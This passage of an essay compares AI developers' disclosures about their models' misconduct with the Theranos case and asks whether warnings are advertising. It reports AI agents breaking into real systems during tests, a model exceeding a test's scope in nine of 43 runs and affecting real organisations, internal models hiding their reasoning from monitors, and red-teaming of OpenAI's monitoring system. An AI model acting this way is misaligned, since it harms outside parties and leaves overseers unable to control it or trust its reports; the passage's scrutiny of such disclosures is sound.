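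OpenAI deserves only partial credit for this disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The disclosure was also incomplete. According to a Reuters report described in *OpenAI will tell us when the world is ending* (Goswami, 2026), researchers found in September that OpenAI's agents had penetrated Hugging Face two months before the main attack. OpenAI also shared details of six episodes in which its models had misbehaved.

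Anthropic has reported that its models broke into real systems too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because the search had left out some records that also involved internet access. It came across those records in August, while assembling material to share with METR.

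Outside evaluation was therefore useful before the evaluators had read anything. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found no further incidents as bad as the first four, although readers may reasonably wonder how far to rely on it to investigate itself.

In another case, outsiders found the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with its usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own findings in August, which Anthropic could not have prevented.

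Other developers have also given evaluators access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which all four companies took part. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its models for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. Theranos, by contrast, showed visitors a machine running a program that produced no result.

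### A working product is not a safe one

Outsiders can easily test whether a model is useful, but they learn much less about whether the developer can control it. A customer might use Claude for years without seeing anything like the behaviour in nine of the institute's 43 runs, because few customers ask it to attack a network with its safeguards off. Even a careful tester may be fooled, since the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it, according to Mills's sources.

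Customers can't test the most powerful models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the general pace of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear only after METR added the scores of internal models. Anthropic and OpenAI staff are now debating whether to stop releasing their best models. That might well be safer, but it would remove users and rivals as a check on what the companies say and leave outside evaluators with much more to do.

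Millions of people can test an AI developer's claim that its model is capable, but the public has to take the developer's word that the model is under control, roughly as Theranos patients had to trust the laboratory. A few outside evaluators have now seen some of the developers' internal records, whereas Theranos patients had no such outside check until the inspectors came.

### Are the warnings advertising?

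Some critics regard even the developers' warnings as a sales technique. Wilkins quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who sums up OpenAI's approach as "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is". Thickstun's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full because of the danger of misuse. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and OpenAI released the complete model before the end of the year.

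The argument has some force, because a company that says its software could overpower its creators is also saying that the software is very good. Reporters tend to repeat such claims because danger makes a better story than routine company news. Wilkins complains that the mainstream press uncritically repeated OpenAI's account of the July attack. Reporters treated Holmes's optimistic claims in much the same way, so a frightening story may need as much checking as an inspiring one.

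But the GPT-2 example shows only that a warning came before an investment. Microsoft could test the model and had other reasons to want a partner in AI research. The theory fits the July attack poorly, because the victim confirmed the attack and METR carried out a brief independent investigation of the agents' actions. Goswami thinks the later revelations deepened OpenAI's "trust gap" as it prepared to sell shares in 2027. A company looking for publicity would be unlikely to choose to admit that it took about a week to recognise its own models' attack.

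Companies also issue warnings for legal reasons. American companies must describe the main risks to investors when they sell shares, and a company is harder to sue over a danger it has warned about. The warnings in Anthropic's filing could therefore be sincere, flattering and legally prudent. A warning can be good advertising and still be true, so the motive behind it is a poor guide to the size of the danger.

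### What the courts have found

No court has found a leading AI developer's claims about its mission to be fraudulent. The best-known case, Musk's suit against OpenAI, failed because he filed it too late, so the outcome neither supports nor refutes his accusation.

The lack of a finding is only mildly reassuring. More than six years passed between the first *Wall Street Journal* article about Theranos and Holmes's conviction, and the leading AI developers have been rich and famous for less time than that. Most of what they say about benefiting humanity is probably puffery, and a court would be more likely to act on a specific false claim about the present, such as a statement that a model had passed a test it had failed.

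Anthropic's share sale has made such a case easier to bring. Under American securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company over a material false statement in its filing without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.
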